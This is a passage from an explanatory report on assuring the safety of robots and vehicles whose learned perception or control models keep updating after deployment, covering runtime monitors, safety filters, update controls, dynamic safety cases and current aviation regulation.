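With no data, the estimate is 50%, and the method also reports how uncertain that estimate is. If the system can't identify the situation, it divides the evidence among the possible situations by probability. For example, if there is an 80% chance that a failure happened in fog, it counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure elsewhere.

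Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector that finds people in road images. The estimates below are for recall, the share of people it found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

One cannot tell from the overall figure that recall is poor in fog. The 95% interval for recall in fog is wide, from about 10% to 44%, because there are only 22 cases, but even its upper end is far below the overall figure.

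The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and 300 samples for each would require about 307,000 labels. The method also can't cover a situation that nobody has thought to define. Recall counts a missed nearby pedestrian the same as a missed distant one, so it doesn't measure harm.

### When the model has changed since the audit

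An audit applies to the model that made the audited predictions, and every update changes that model slightly. Suppose an audit shows that the robot misjudges whether a patch is passable for at most 1% of patches, and each later update changes its judgement of 0.1% of patches. In the worst case, every change is a new error, so the bound on the error rate rises to 2% after ten updates and to 50% after 490, which takes about eight minutes at one update per second.

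Software can run the audited model and the current model on the same unlabelled photographs and count how often they disagree. If conditions are the same as in the audit, the current model's error rate can't exceed the audited model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. This bounds how much error the updates have added, but it would not reveal that the tyres had worn smooth.

The software could also test each new model on the old audited images. This takes little effort, but if the system repeatedly uses the same images to accept or reject updates, it will favour models that happen to do well on them. The images also show the estate only as it was on the day of the audit.

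CUBICS has a similar problem, because it assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and never discounts old evidence. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 people, and an update then cuts its recall to 50%. After another 100 cases, the estimate from all 1,100 cases is still 91%. Clearing the record after every update would remove the outdated evidence, but a robot that updates once a second would have only ten images, most of them unlabelled, for judging each version.

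## What can limit the harm of a wrong update?

Even with monitoring and audits, a robot that keeps learning will sometimes drive with a wrong model before anyone notices. Engineers can design the control system so that a wrong model wastes time or energy but can't cause a crash. They can also restrict which updates reach the robot.

### A fixed model beside the learned one

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, keep two models of the same machine. They write its true motion as

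$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + g(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action. The fixed model is $A x_t + B u_t$, and $g$ is everything it leaves out. The learned model adds an estimate of $g$, which changes as data arrive. At each step, the planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost under the learned model. But it considers only sequences that would be safe under the fixed model for every error $g$ in a set $W$. Engineers choose $W$ beforehand, and learning never changes it.

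The planner allows for the unknown error by tightening the limits. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of the centre of a path. Its steering halves any deviation from the plan at each step, and effects missing from the fixed model push it sideways by up to 0.1 m per step. The robot can be up to 0.1 m off its plan after one step, up to 0.15 m after two and never more than 0.2 m. If the plan stays within 0.8 m of the centre, the robot stays within 1 m, however wrong the learned model is. The plan must also end in a region where a fixed steering rule can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely, so that the next search will also find a safe plan.

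Aswani and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor by deliberately making its learning unstable, so that it learned a wrong model. The controller still prevented crashes into the ground.

The guarantee depends on $W$. If the sideways pushes can reach 0.3 m, the robot can be 0.6 m off its plan and 1.4 m from the centre. Engineers have to check $W$. For a simulated jet-engine compressor, Aswani and colleagues calculated the largest error of their linear model and added a safety margin that they chose by judgement. Software could also compare each observed movement with the fixed model's prediction and raise an alarm if the difference falls outside $W$, but this would check $W$ only in states that the machine has visited.

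### Braking on a road of unknown grip

A car's stopping distance, ignoring reaction time, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ here the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that estimates this friction during driving, along with its uncertainty. If the estimate is 0.8, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.4 m to stop. If engineers instead assume that friction may be as low as 0.3, it needs 17 m.

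The table shows what happens if a stationary obstacle appears at either distance and the car brakes as hard as the road allows.

| True friction | Distance needed | Gap of 6.4 m (learned value) | Gap of 17 m (assumed floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 m | Stops just in time | Stops with 10.6 m to spare |
| 0.4 | 12.7 m | Hits at 7.1 m/s | Stops with 4.2 m to spare |
| 0.1 (ice) | 51 m | Hits at 9.4 m/s | Hits at 8.2 m/s |

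In a design like that of Aswani and colleagues, the friction floor sets the gap. The learned value can still affect which road the car takes, or how early and gently it starts to brake. It could also lengthen the gap when it falls below the floor, but it must never shorten the gap. Ordinary driving gives little reason to relax this rule, because braking at 2 m/s² without sliding shows only that friction was at least 0.2 on road the car has already passed.

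### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Runtime assurance* leaves the learned controller in charge until a monitor finds that the controller is about to take the machine somewhere unsafe. Then a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. It only has to bring the machine back to safety, not do the whole task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating "capability" from "authority".

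Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simpler controller can do that. The monitor predicts the state $\hat{x}$ that the machine will reach after a short time $T$ if it carries out the proposed action. The switching rule is

$$\text{keep the learned controller if } \hat{x}(t+T) \in R, \text{ otherwise switch now.}$$

The monitor must switch to the simpler controller while the machine is still inside $R$. For the car at 10 m/s with a friction floor of 0.3, $R$ contains every position at least 17 m from the obstacle. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 1 m between checks. At 17.5 m the car can still stop, but by the next check it would be at 16.5 m, so the simpler controller must brake immediately. If the switch were delayed until that check, the car would still be driving normally and well short of the obstacle, but it could not stop in time if friction were at the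 floor.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, prove a result of this kind for a recovery controller that steers towards a safe reference path. If the switch happens at time $\tau$, inside the region they have certified, the distance $D$ from the path satisfies

$$D(t) \le e^{-\gamma (t - \tau)}\, D(\tau),$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery. The proof concerns only the recovery controller, so it remains valid when the learned controller changes. This is a large advantage for a system that keeps updating. On a full-size racing car in the rain, the method repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip.

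The monitor still has to predict where the learned controller will take the machine before the recovery controller can act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They verified two simple path-following controllers offline, which took about 100 minutes each. They then injected faults into the main controller, in simulation by reversing its steering, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in any run.

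| Prediction time | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip, circular path | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the verification, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same method failed with every set of controllers. The engineers had verified the recovery region for a robot without wheel slip or motor delay, so the region was too large for the real one. The longer prediction time added a safety margin, which they found by experiment. Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive on an urban test track with a prediction time of 0.6 s. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 m, and the simple controllers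 intervened about once per run. Three runs are too few to show that 0.6 s is enough, and only 0.75 s had worked in every earlier test.

Here the engineers check the recovery region beforehand, and the monitor checks during operation whether the predicted state lies inside it. For the estate robot on firm ground, recovery could mean stopping. Stopping doesn't help in a bog, so the robot has to switch to recovery before it reaches the soft ground.

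### Changing an action as little as possible

A *safety filter* corrects individual actions instead of replacing the controller. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) propose a filter that looks among the actions that still leave a safe path to a known safe set for the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. If the proposal already leaves such a path, the filter doesn't change it.

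Another common version limits how fast the machine may approach a hazard. If $h$ is the distance to the hazard, the filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h .$$

With $\alpha = 10$ per second, a robot hand 10 cm from a glass may approach it at up to 1 m/s, but a hand 1 cm away may approach at only 0.1 m/s.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) applied such a filter to a robot arm whose controller uses camera images and plain-language instructions. The filter protected one object that the arm was supposed to leave alone. In simulation, the object was disturbed by more than 1 mm in 65.6% of attempts without the filter and 27.3% with it, while the task completion rate hardly changed (62.9% without and 61.4% with). On a real arm, the filter reduced contacts from 11 to 3 in 16 attempts, and completed placements fell from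 13 to 11.

The remaining collisions are unsurprising, because the mathematical guarantee requires a stationary hazard whose shape and position are known exactly. The real filter gets the shape and position from cameras. It checks that the tracked object still looks the same and hasn't jumped too far, but it can't verify that this is the right object. In six of 624 simulated attempts, the hazard was misnamed and the filter guarded against the wrong object. When no action satisfied the constraints, the software carried out the unfiltered action. A safer design would stop the arm or switch to a verified controller.

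Filtering can also reduce performance. In *SAGE* (2026), a filter cut the number of time steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand but lowered task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. Training the controllers to work with the filter raised success to 71.0% and reduced collisions further.

A safety filter can also become outdated. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) found that a filter prepared offline reduced the share of safe runs on one task from 57.8% to 18.2%, whereas a filter that adapted online raised it to 80.2%. However, an adaptive filter is itself a changing model, so its updates need the same scrutiny as the updates whose harm it is meant to limit.

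### Deciding which updates to accept

None of these designs repairs the learned model. A robot could switch to its simple controller, recover, switch back and make the same mistake again. Engineers therefore also need to control updates to the model.

One option is to limit how far updates can move the model's weights from their approved values. For example, a robot might score terrain as $s = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of image features scaled to length 1 and $w$ holds the weights, and cross only ground that scores above 0.5. If the total change in $w$ has length at most 0.05, no score changes by more than 0.05, so ground that the approved model scored below 0.45 stays off limits. The limit has to apply to the total change, because 20 updates of length 0.05 in the same direction could move a score from 0 to 1.

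Training only a small part of a deep network doesn't limit how much its output can change, because a few parameters can have a large effect. A simpler method is to freeze the approved network, train a correction beside it and clip the correction, for instance to between −0.1 and 0.1. Snow that the approved network scores at 0.2 can then score at most 0.3, even if it is easy to cross. A person would have to approve a larger change.

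Updates between missions allow more checks. The new model can first run in *shadow mode*, where it receives the same images as the old model while only the old model drives. If the two models classify 10,000 patches as passable or impassable and disagree on 40, a person need only label those 40 to learn which model makes fewer errors, because on the rest the models are either both right or both wrong. If the new model is right on 30 of the 40, it makes 20 fewer errors than the old one. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, where the new model would have driven, or how other road users would have reacted.

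Testing each update on labelled images that the learner never trains on can catch some shared mistakes. Dangerous cases need their own pass mark, because an improvement on 100 pictures of grass shouldn't compensate for one pond that the model now misclassifies as passable. Each test gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing and the robot produces one every night, the chance that at least one passes within 20 nights is 64%. Regularly replacing some of the images and setting a stricter pass mark both reduce this risk.

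*Staged release* then gives the new version to a few machines first. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that work eight hours a day, a version that fails on average once every 100 hours would cause about 560 failures a week. If only ten robots received it, they would have five or six. But if the version fails on average once every 10,000 hours, there is about a 95% chance that a week's trial on ten robots will pass without a failure, and the full fleet would then have five or six failures a week. A trial in July also doesn't test how the new version performs in frost.

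If a failure occurs, the operator needs to know which version each machine was running, what data produced it and which tests it passed. *Rollback* restores an earlier version, much like the resets used in test-time adaptation. Restoring the parameters alone may not be enough, because wrong scores in a replay store like COTRATE's could cause the restored model to learn the same mistake again. Rollback should therefore also restore the stored examples and any running statistics that the model uses. It can help prevent further accidents, but it can't undo physical damage that has already happened.

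### One model per robot or one for the fleet

If 1,000 robots update their models on board, they soon have 1,000 different models, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Fleet-wide updates give engineers one model to test, but they also spread any mistake to every robot. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a harmful update each month. If the robots learn independently, about ten will have a harmful update that month. If they share a model, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is the same, but a thousand simultaneous failures could overwhelm anyone trying to help. Separate models can also fail together, since the first snow may mislead every robot that uses the same learning method.

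A fleet collects more evidence about rare events than a single robot. If a gate swings open once in 10,000 passes, a robot that makes 1,000 passes will probably never see it happen, but 1,000 such robots will record about 100 cases. Santos and Tumer (2026), in *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment*, propose a world model that a team of robots shares and updates from all their observations. They stress that predicted improvements must match what the robots then achieve, and conclude that current world models have not yet proved reliable enough for this use. A shared model also accounts less well for differences between robots, such as one robot's worn tyres. A reasonable compromise is to send all the robots the same tested model and let each one learn only a small, clipped correction.

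### Are the bounds too cautious or too trusting?

The main objection to these designs is that safe bounds remove much of the benefit of learning, while more permissive bounds may be false. On a dry road, a friction floor of 0.3 makes the car keep 17 m from an obstacle even after it has learned that 6.4 m is enough. Raising the floor to 0.6 reduces the distance to 8.5 m, but friction on snow is lower than 0.6.

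Most of what the estate robot learns concerns effort, comfort and the choice of route, and it can improve these without changing the safety limits. Evidence can also sometimes narrow a bound safely. In *Planning to Learn*, Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) start with a range that must contain an unknown physical parameter. After each movement, they narrow the range only as far as the largest possible disturbance allows, and the planner uses it to take less cautious paths.

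They tested this on a small drone, starting with an inaccurate estimate of how strongly its motors would lift it. The first estimate was 13.5, within a permitted range of 11.5 to 15.5, and the measured value was 12.26. The drone began to sink, corrected its estimate within about half a second and reached its goal in all 15 runs. Its estimate was off by about 0.3 on average, but the guaranteed range narrowed only from ±2 to about ±1.1. A guarantee therefore improves more slowly than the estimate. It also holds only if the parameter stays constant, and the motors' lift depends partly on the battery's charge.

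In another test, Srinivasan and colleagues subjected a simulated four-legged robot to larger disturbances than the method assumed. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 runs with learning, compared with 24 of 40 with a controller that didn't learn. This is good evidence that learning helped, but the guarantee didn't apply to any of these runs because the disturbances violated its main assumption.

Errors in perception are harder to contain, because all these designs measure safety from the sensed state. In one of the simulated tests by Agarwal and Raghunathan, the arm disturbed the object in 46.0% of attempts without the filter. With the filter, the figure was 30.3% when it kept using the object's starting position, 22.4% when it used camera tracking, and 18.4% when it received the object's exact shape and motion. If a car measures a 12 m gap as 17 m, it will hit the obstacle at 5.4 m/s on a road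 with friction of 0.3, even though the floor is correct.

Engineers can widen the gap to allow for a known measurement error. If the car needs a gap of 17 m and its measurement may be wrong by up to 2 m, it should keep a measured 19 m. This margin doesn't help if the car fails to detect an obstacle. A surveyed map can help with hazards that don't move. The landowner can mark the pond once, and software can keep the robot out of that area whatever score its camera model gives the water. The robot then only needs to estimate its own position accurately enough. It still depends on its sensors for hazards that aren't on the map, such as a tree that fell across the track last night.

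## What would a safety case for a changing model have to show?

Limits on actions and updates reduce the harm a wrong model can do, but somebody still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to use. A safety case supports that decision by splitting one broad claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Learning during operation undermines much of that evidence.

### A safety case for a fixed model

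AMLAS is a method for building the safety case for one learned component of a larger system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages with the example of a car's stop-sign detector:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers analyse the hazards and decide what the detector must do. It has to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, report false signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
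2. *Requirements.* They turn these needs into a target that software can measure. Here it is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. The detector must reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
3. *Data.* They check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's pictures come from Germany, so they remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few pictures show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.
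4. *Learning.* Developers record their design choices and test candidate models on data set aside for this purpose.
5. *Verification.* Engineers test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used and that deliberately include many hard cases. Sometimes they can also prove a property, for instance that fog below a certain density changes no classification in the test set.
6. *Deployment.* They repeat the tests on the car's own hardware and set up monitors for the assumptions made earlier.

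In the AMLAS example, engineers have to rerun the verification tests just because the car's computer stores the model's weights less precisely than the development computer did. A training step on board also changes the weights, and it is meant to change the model's output. The table shows how such an update affects the evidence from each stage.

| Stage | Evidence for the fixed model | After an update on board |
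|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Still valid if the robot's task, body and surroundings are the same |
| Requirements | Measurable targets and the reasons for them | Still valid, but with no limit on how far the model may change |
| Data | Records and checks of the training data | Nobody has reviewed the new examples |
| Learning | Log of design choices, internal test results | The log ends before the latest training |
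| Verification | Independent tests and proofs | The results describe earlier parameters |
| Deployment | Hardware tests and monitors | The tests used the earlier model, and the alarm levels may no longer suit the new one |

The 3,000 images graded by the estate robot's operator might pass every check. After a month, though, they are a small part of the model's training data, and the rest may include pseudo-labels that no person has seen. A safety case that still describes the summer model would then be misleading. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli quotes a warning about such gaps from the inquiry into an RAF Nimrod accident, which criticised "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

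Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning done before deployment, and they leave continuous assurance to future work. Engineers who want to let a model learn after deployment have three main strategies.

### Re-arguing after every update

The most direct strategy is to rebuild the safety case each time the model changes. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to reduce the work. Engineers first derive monitors from the assumptions in the original case. If a speech recogniser's case assumes adult voices, for example, a monitor detects children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, a person works out which parts of the case the change affects. The best response may be to restrict how the system is used. If the model needs retraining, engineers retrain only part of it where they can,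 and repeat only the affected AMLAS activities.

Picardi and colleagues suggest that engineers may not have to repeat their checks on old data and on frozen parts of the network. COTRATE, which trains a small network on top of a frozen one, would suit this kind of transfer assurance. The hazard analysis, the review of the old images and the records of the frozen network could carry over, but the new model would still need testing as a whole because the retrained part affects every final terrain score.

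Another limit is that Picardi and colleagues illustrate the proposal with examples but do not test it on a working system. It also covers only offline retraining, and they say they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring models that learn incrementally. On the estate, a person could review one update each morning, but not one every second.

Automation can help update an assurance case when the system's changes are simple enough. The *ENTRUST* method produces a new version of the case each time the system reconfigures itself, and *Architecting Trustworthy Self adaptive Systems* (2019) demonstrates it on an unmanned underwater vehicle. The method relies on model checkers, programs that examine the possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. Large neural networks are much harder to check this way, and Paterson and colleagues note that formal verification does not yet scale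 to many of the networks used in industry.

### Arguing about the update process

A safety case can instead claim that the procedure for making and testing updates is good enough, so nobody has to approve each model. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, including one for changes over time. That template's main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

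For a learning robot, this argument requires knowing what fraction of proposed updates are harmful and what fraction of those the tests miss. Suppose that 2% are harmful and the tests miss one in ten of those. Each proposed update then has a 0.2% chance of installing a harmful model. If updates are independent and the learner proposes one a night, the chance of installing at least one harmful model in a year is 52%. At one proposed update per second, the robot would install about 58 harmful models, on average, in an eight-hour day.

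Engineers can estimate the miss rate by deliberately creating harmful updates, for instance by training a model on photographs in which the pond is labelled as passable. If the tests reject all 300 of 300 such updates, the miss rate for that kind of fault is probably below 1%. The estimate doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to create. The share of harmful updates can also change suddenly, since a robot that encounters snow for the first time may propose many bad updates in a row.

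### Arguing from a fixed envelope

The remaining strategy is to claim that the robot stays safe whatever the model predicts, because fixed components limit its actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends this general approach over making the learned model the trusted core of the system. If model updates cannot change those limits, the evidence for the limits stays valid after any number of updates.

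The evidence must cover everything the envelope depends on. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot strayed too far from its path because the verification of its backup controllers left out wheel slip and motor delay. The envelope must also get its information from somewhere other than the learning model. A fixed rule such as "never drive onto soft ground" offers little protection if only the changing model can recognise soft ground.

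### Safety cases that change during operation

All three strategies depend on assumptions that may stop being true after the robot enters service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) therefore proposes linking the safety argument to operational data, and gives an example from aviation. In Habli's description, engineers identify the doubtful parts of the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse whether confidence has changed, and respond. A rule might give an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a set level, or remove a branch of the argument when an assumption fails. On the estate, a rule could remove the summer braking tests from the safety case when the temperature drops below freezing, and keep the robot in its shed until somebody has tested it on frost.

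Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, show how software can display such changes by colouring each claim green, orange or red as data arrive. Under the strict version of their rules, one red sub-claim turns the claim above it red. They advise stopping operation if the estimated risk exceeds the permitted level.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through the calculation for an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. Their main concern is *practical drift*, in which people gradually relax safety measures because nothing has gone wrong. This differs from both environment drift and model drift. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, a safeguard that disconnects the network works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators then delay the disconnection to save time on the runway,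 and the safeguard fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. The updated estimate of its reliability is

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} \approx 71\%.$$

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden. Together, the two changes increase the estimated probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operators relax emergency braking as well, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

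This calculation can detect a growing risk before an accident but, like the CUBICS estimates, it pools evidence from before and after a change. The relaxed safeguard worked in only six of ten operations, yet including the 32 earlier tests raises the estimate to 71%.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, combine a safety argument that changes with mathematical proof. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store. A fixed *safety wrapper* slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. They used a model checker to prove that the wrapper's state machine (209 states) can never get stuck and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs. They also built software that reruns a second model checker, PRISM, and regenerates the matching part of the safety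 argument whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties PRISM checks. So far they have built only the design stage of their framework, and the monitoring and post-update stages are future work.

An up-to-date argument can still contain a mistake. Abeywickrama and colleagues say one of their properties guarantees that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. The printed formula instead requires every mission to reach critical radiation and emergency mode at some point, so a patrol that encountered only safe radiation levels would violate it. Rerunning the check after each change would not reveal this mismatch.

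Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the confidence in a claim every few frames. They tested the method on a detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator. After $r$ successes and $s$ violations, the evidence divides into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

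The method starts with evidence from earlier tests, in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. It adds some uncertainty about the quality of the test data. During the drive, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames with one violation give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method merges this with the existing evidence, then immediately moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations, so confidence falls quickly and recovers slowly. In the simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained.

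The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road would not have. The threshold is also lenient. A detector that misses two of five cones in every frame has a recall of only 60%, but no frame counts as a violation, so confidence in the claim keeps rising.

The aircraft, inspection and cone examples show how to revise an argument about a component that does not learn during operation. This is easier than revising an argument about a component that keeps changing. Even for fixed components, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* finds that practical applications remain scarce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence, the computation needed to revise arguments automatically and a lack of common standards.

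### A safety argument for the estate robot

The estate robot's safety case could combine the envelope and process strategies, with a dynamic link to the monitors. Suppose its top claim is that, whatever its terrain model has learned, the robot will cause fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours when inspecting fences on this estate in daylight at no more than one metre per second. The table divides this claim into four sub-claims. Its last column lists *defeaters*, Bloomfield and colleagues' term for reasons a claim might not hold.

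| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The robot avoids mapped hazards and stops for obstacles, whatever the terrain scores | Survey of the estate, braking tests on wet grass with a full toolbox, tests of a fixed obstacle detector | Soft ground is on no map |
| Monitor | The robot stops in time if slip, tilt or position error exceeds the tested range | Measured stopping distances after deliberate faults | Slip appears only once the wheels are on soft ground |
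| Update rule | Updates happen only at night, never move a score more than 0.1 from its approved value, and cannot alter the envelope or monitor | Code review, attempts to install harmful updates, a rehearsed rollback | A small change matters near the cut-off of 0.5 |
| Audit | People check random samples of the current model's scores, including for ground it avoids, and learning stops if a check fails or is overdue | Dated labels that record the model version | Samples contain few rare conditions |

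An especially useful test of the envelope is to replace the terrain model with a program that gives all ground a perfect score, then check whether the robot still stays safe, because no later update could make dangerous ground score higher. The monitor should also record every breach of an assumption so that engineers have evidence of any violation that would invalidate the safety case, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends.

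The safety case is weakest on soft ground. The robot would probably fail the perfect-score test at the edge of a bog, because the obstacle detector can't recognise a bog and the slip monitor reacts too late. On soft ground, the envelope therefore still depends on the terrain model. If the approved model scores the bog at 0.45, an update within the permitted 0.1 can raise the score to 0.55 and cause the robot to drive in.

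The engineers could let updates close ground to the robot but require a person's approval to open it. This prevents an update from opening the bog, but the approved model may still be wrong. It learned on a dry summer day, and after three weeks of rain it might score a flooded meadow at 0.9. An audit would find the error only if it took place after the rain and before the robot crossed the meadow.

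Narrowing the top claim is the better solution. After heavy rain, the safety case would allow the robot only on gravel tracks that a person has recently inspected, so the robot would have to leave the fences beyond the meadow until later.

### How much accident-free driving can show

One objection is that operating data come mostly from ordinary conditions and reveal little about rare hazards. To support the top claim at 95% confidence from driving data alone, the robot would need about 300,000 hours without a serious accident, which would take more than a century at eight hours a day. Those hours would also have to be representative of the current model and the conditions it will face.

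The shortage is worse for a particular hazard. If the robot spends one hour in a thousand beside soft ground, a year of work includes only about three such hours. Three hours without an accident would show, at the same level of confidence, only that accidents happen less than about once per hour spent beside soft ground.

Some methods count irrelevant experience as evidence that a model works. In Herd and Heinemann's published procedure, a frame with no cones in range counts as a success, so a long drive on a road without cones increases confidence that the detector can find them. Counting only frames with cones in range would correct this, but confidence would then grow much more slowly.

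One reply is that accidents usually have warning signs, which are more frequent. Habli notes that accidents are rarely total surprises, and Picardi and colleagues suggest monitoring events such as emergency stops. Suppose the estate robot slips badly once every 50 hours and one bad slip in 1,000 ends in a serious accident. That is one serious accident every 50,000 hours, twice the permitted rate. A few months of driving can give a fair estimate of how often the robot slips badly, but not of what share of those slips end in serious accidents. An update that leads the robot onto steeper banks could increase that share without making slips more frequent.

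Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt calculated probabilities of very rare events. Their partial answer is to use relative measures, such as the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk. In their example, this ratio is 1.49 after the first change. The ratio is useful for detecting an increase in risk, but it can't show that the approved risk was estimated correctly.

Evidence about rare hazards therefore has to come mainly from deliberate tests, as in AMLAS, where the verification data include more hard cases than ordinary use would. For the estate robot, engineers could soak a strip of ground and drive the tethered robot onto it with each kind of load. Data from operation are more useful for disproving assumptions. For example, a single deep wheel rut is enough reason to keep the robot off ground that the safety case treats as firm, but 1,000 hours on gravel without incident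 don't justify letting it onto the meadow.

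## What do regulators and standards allow today?

A manufacturer with a good safety case must still follow the rules for its kind of product. As of late 2026, those rules treat a model that changes itself in service very differently from one that engineers retrain, test and release as a new version. EU product law allows some learning after sale if the manufacturer has planned for it. Aviation guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval, and vehicle approval relies on identifiable software versions.

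### Aircraft

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a model "learned" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning" if it continues to change.

The designer of a learned model provides the safety evidence before the model enters service, and the aircraft's ordinary safety programme then monitors it. The designer may record data in flight, retrain the model and release an update, but each new version needs its own assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the model can be updated. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned models, but not its current guidance on checking software. Engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a written requirement, which they can't do for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

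Nobody can qualify every version of a model that keeps learning, so the safety argument has to cover the learning itself. The FAA says designers must build assurance into either the operating environment or the learning process. These options resemble the fixed-envelope and update-process strategies for a safety case. In its roadmap, the FAA also warns that a learning model may learn inaccurate information or adapt in a way that weakens its original safety. It therefore treats such systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

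The roadmap is a plan, so it does not itself prohibit learning in flight, but it offers no accepted method for approving such learning. Recurrent certification would also be insufficient, because a model could change the day after it passed an annual inspection.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has no published method for approving online learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and explicitly excludes online learning. The paper gives applicants an early indication of what EASA may expect, but it is not definitive guidance.

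Issue 02 also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D or below. EASA explains that methods for demonstrating safety, such as showing how well a model will perform on new data, are less mature for unsupervised learning. Issue 02 mentions that the two can be combined in semi-supervised learning. A cautious applicant would assume that the stricter limit applies to semi-supervised learning, even if the model never changes after approval.

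The paper also treats unfamiliar data differently from online learning. EASA calls an input a *novelty* if it fits the written operating conditions only because they omit something important. On the estate, snow would be a novelty if the conditions specified temperature and daylight but not ground cover. EASA expects engineers to analyse the novelty before deciding whether to extend the operating conditions to include it, whereas a robot that learns on board could be training on the snow within a second.

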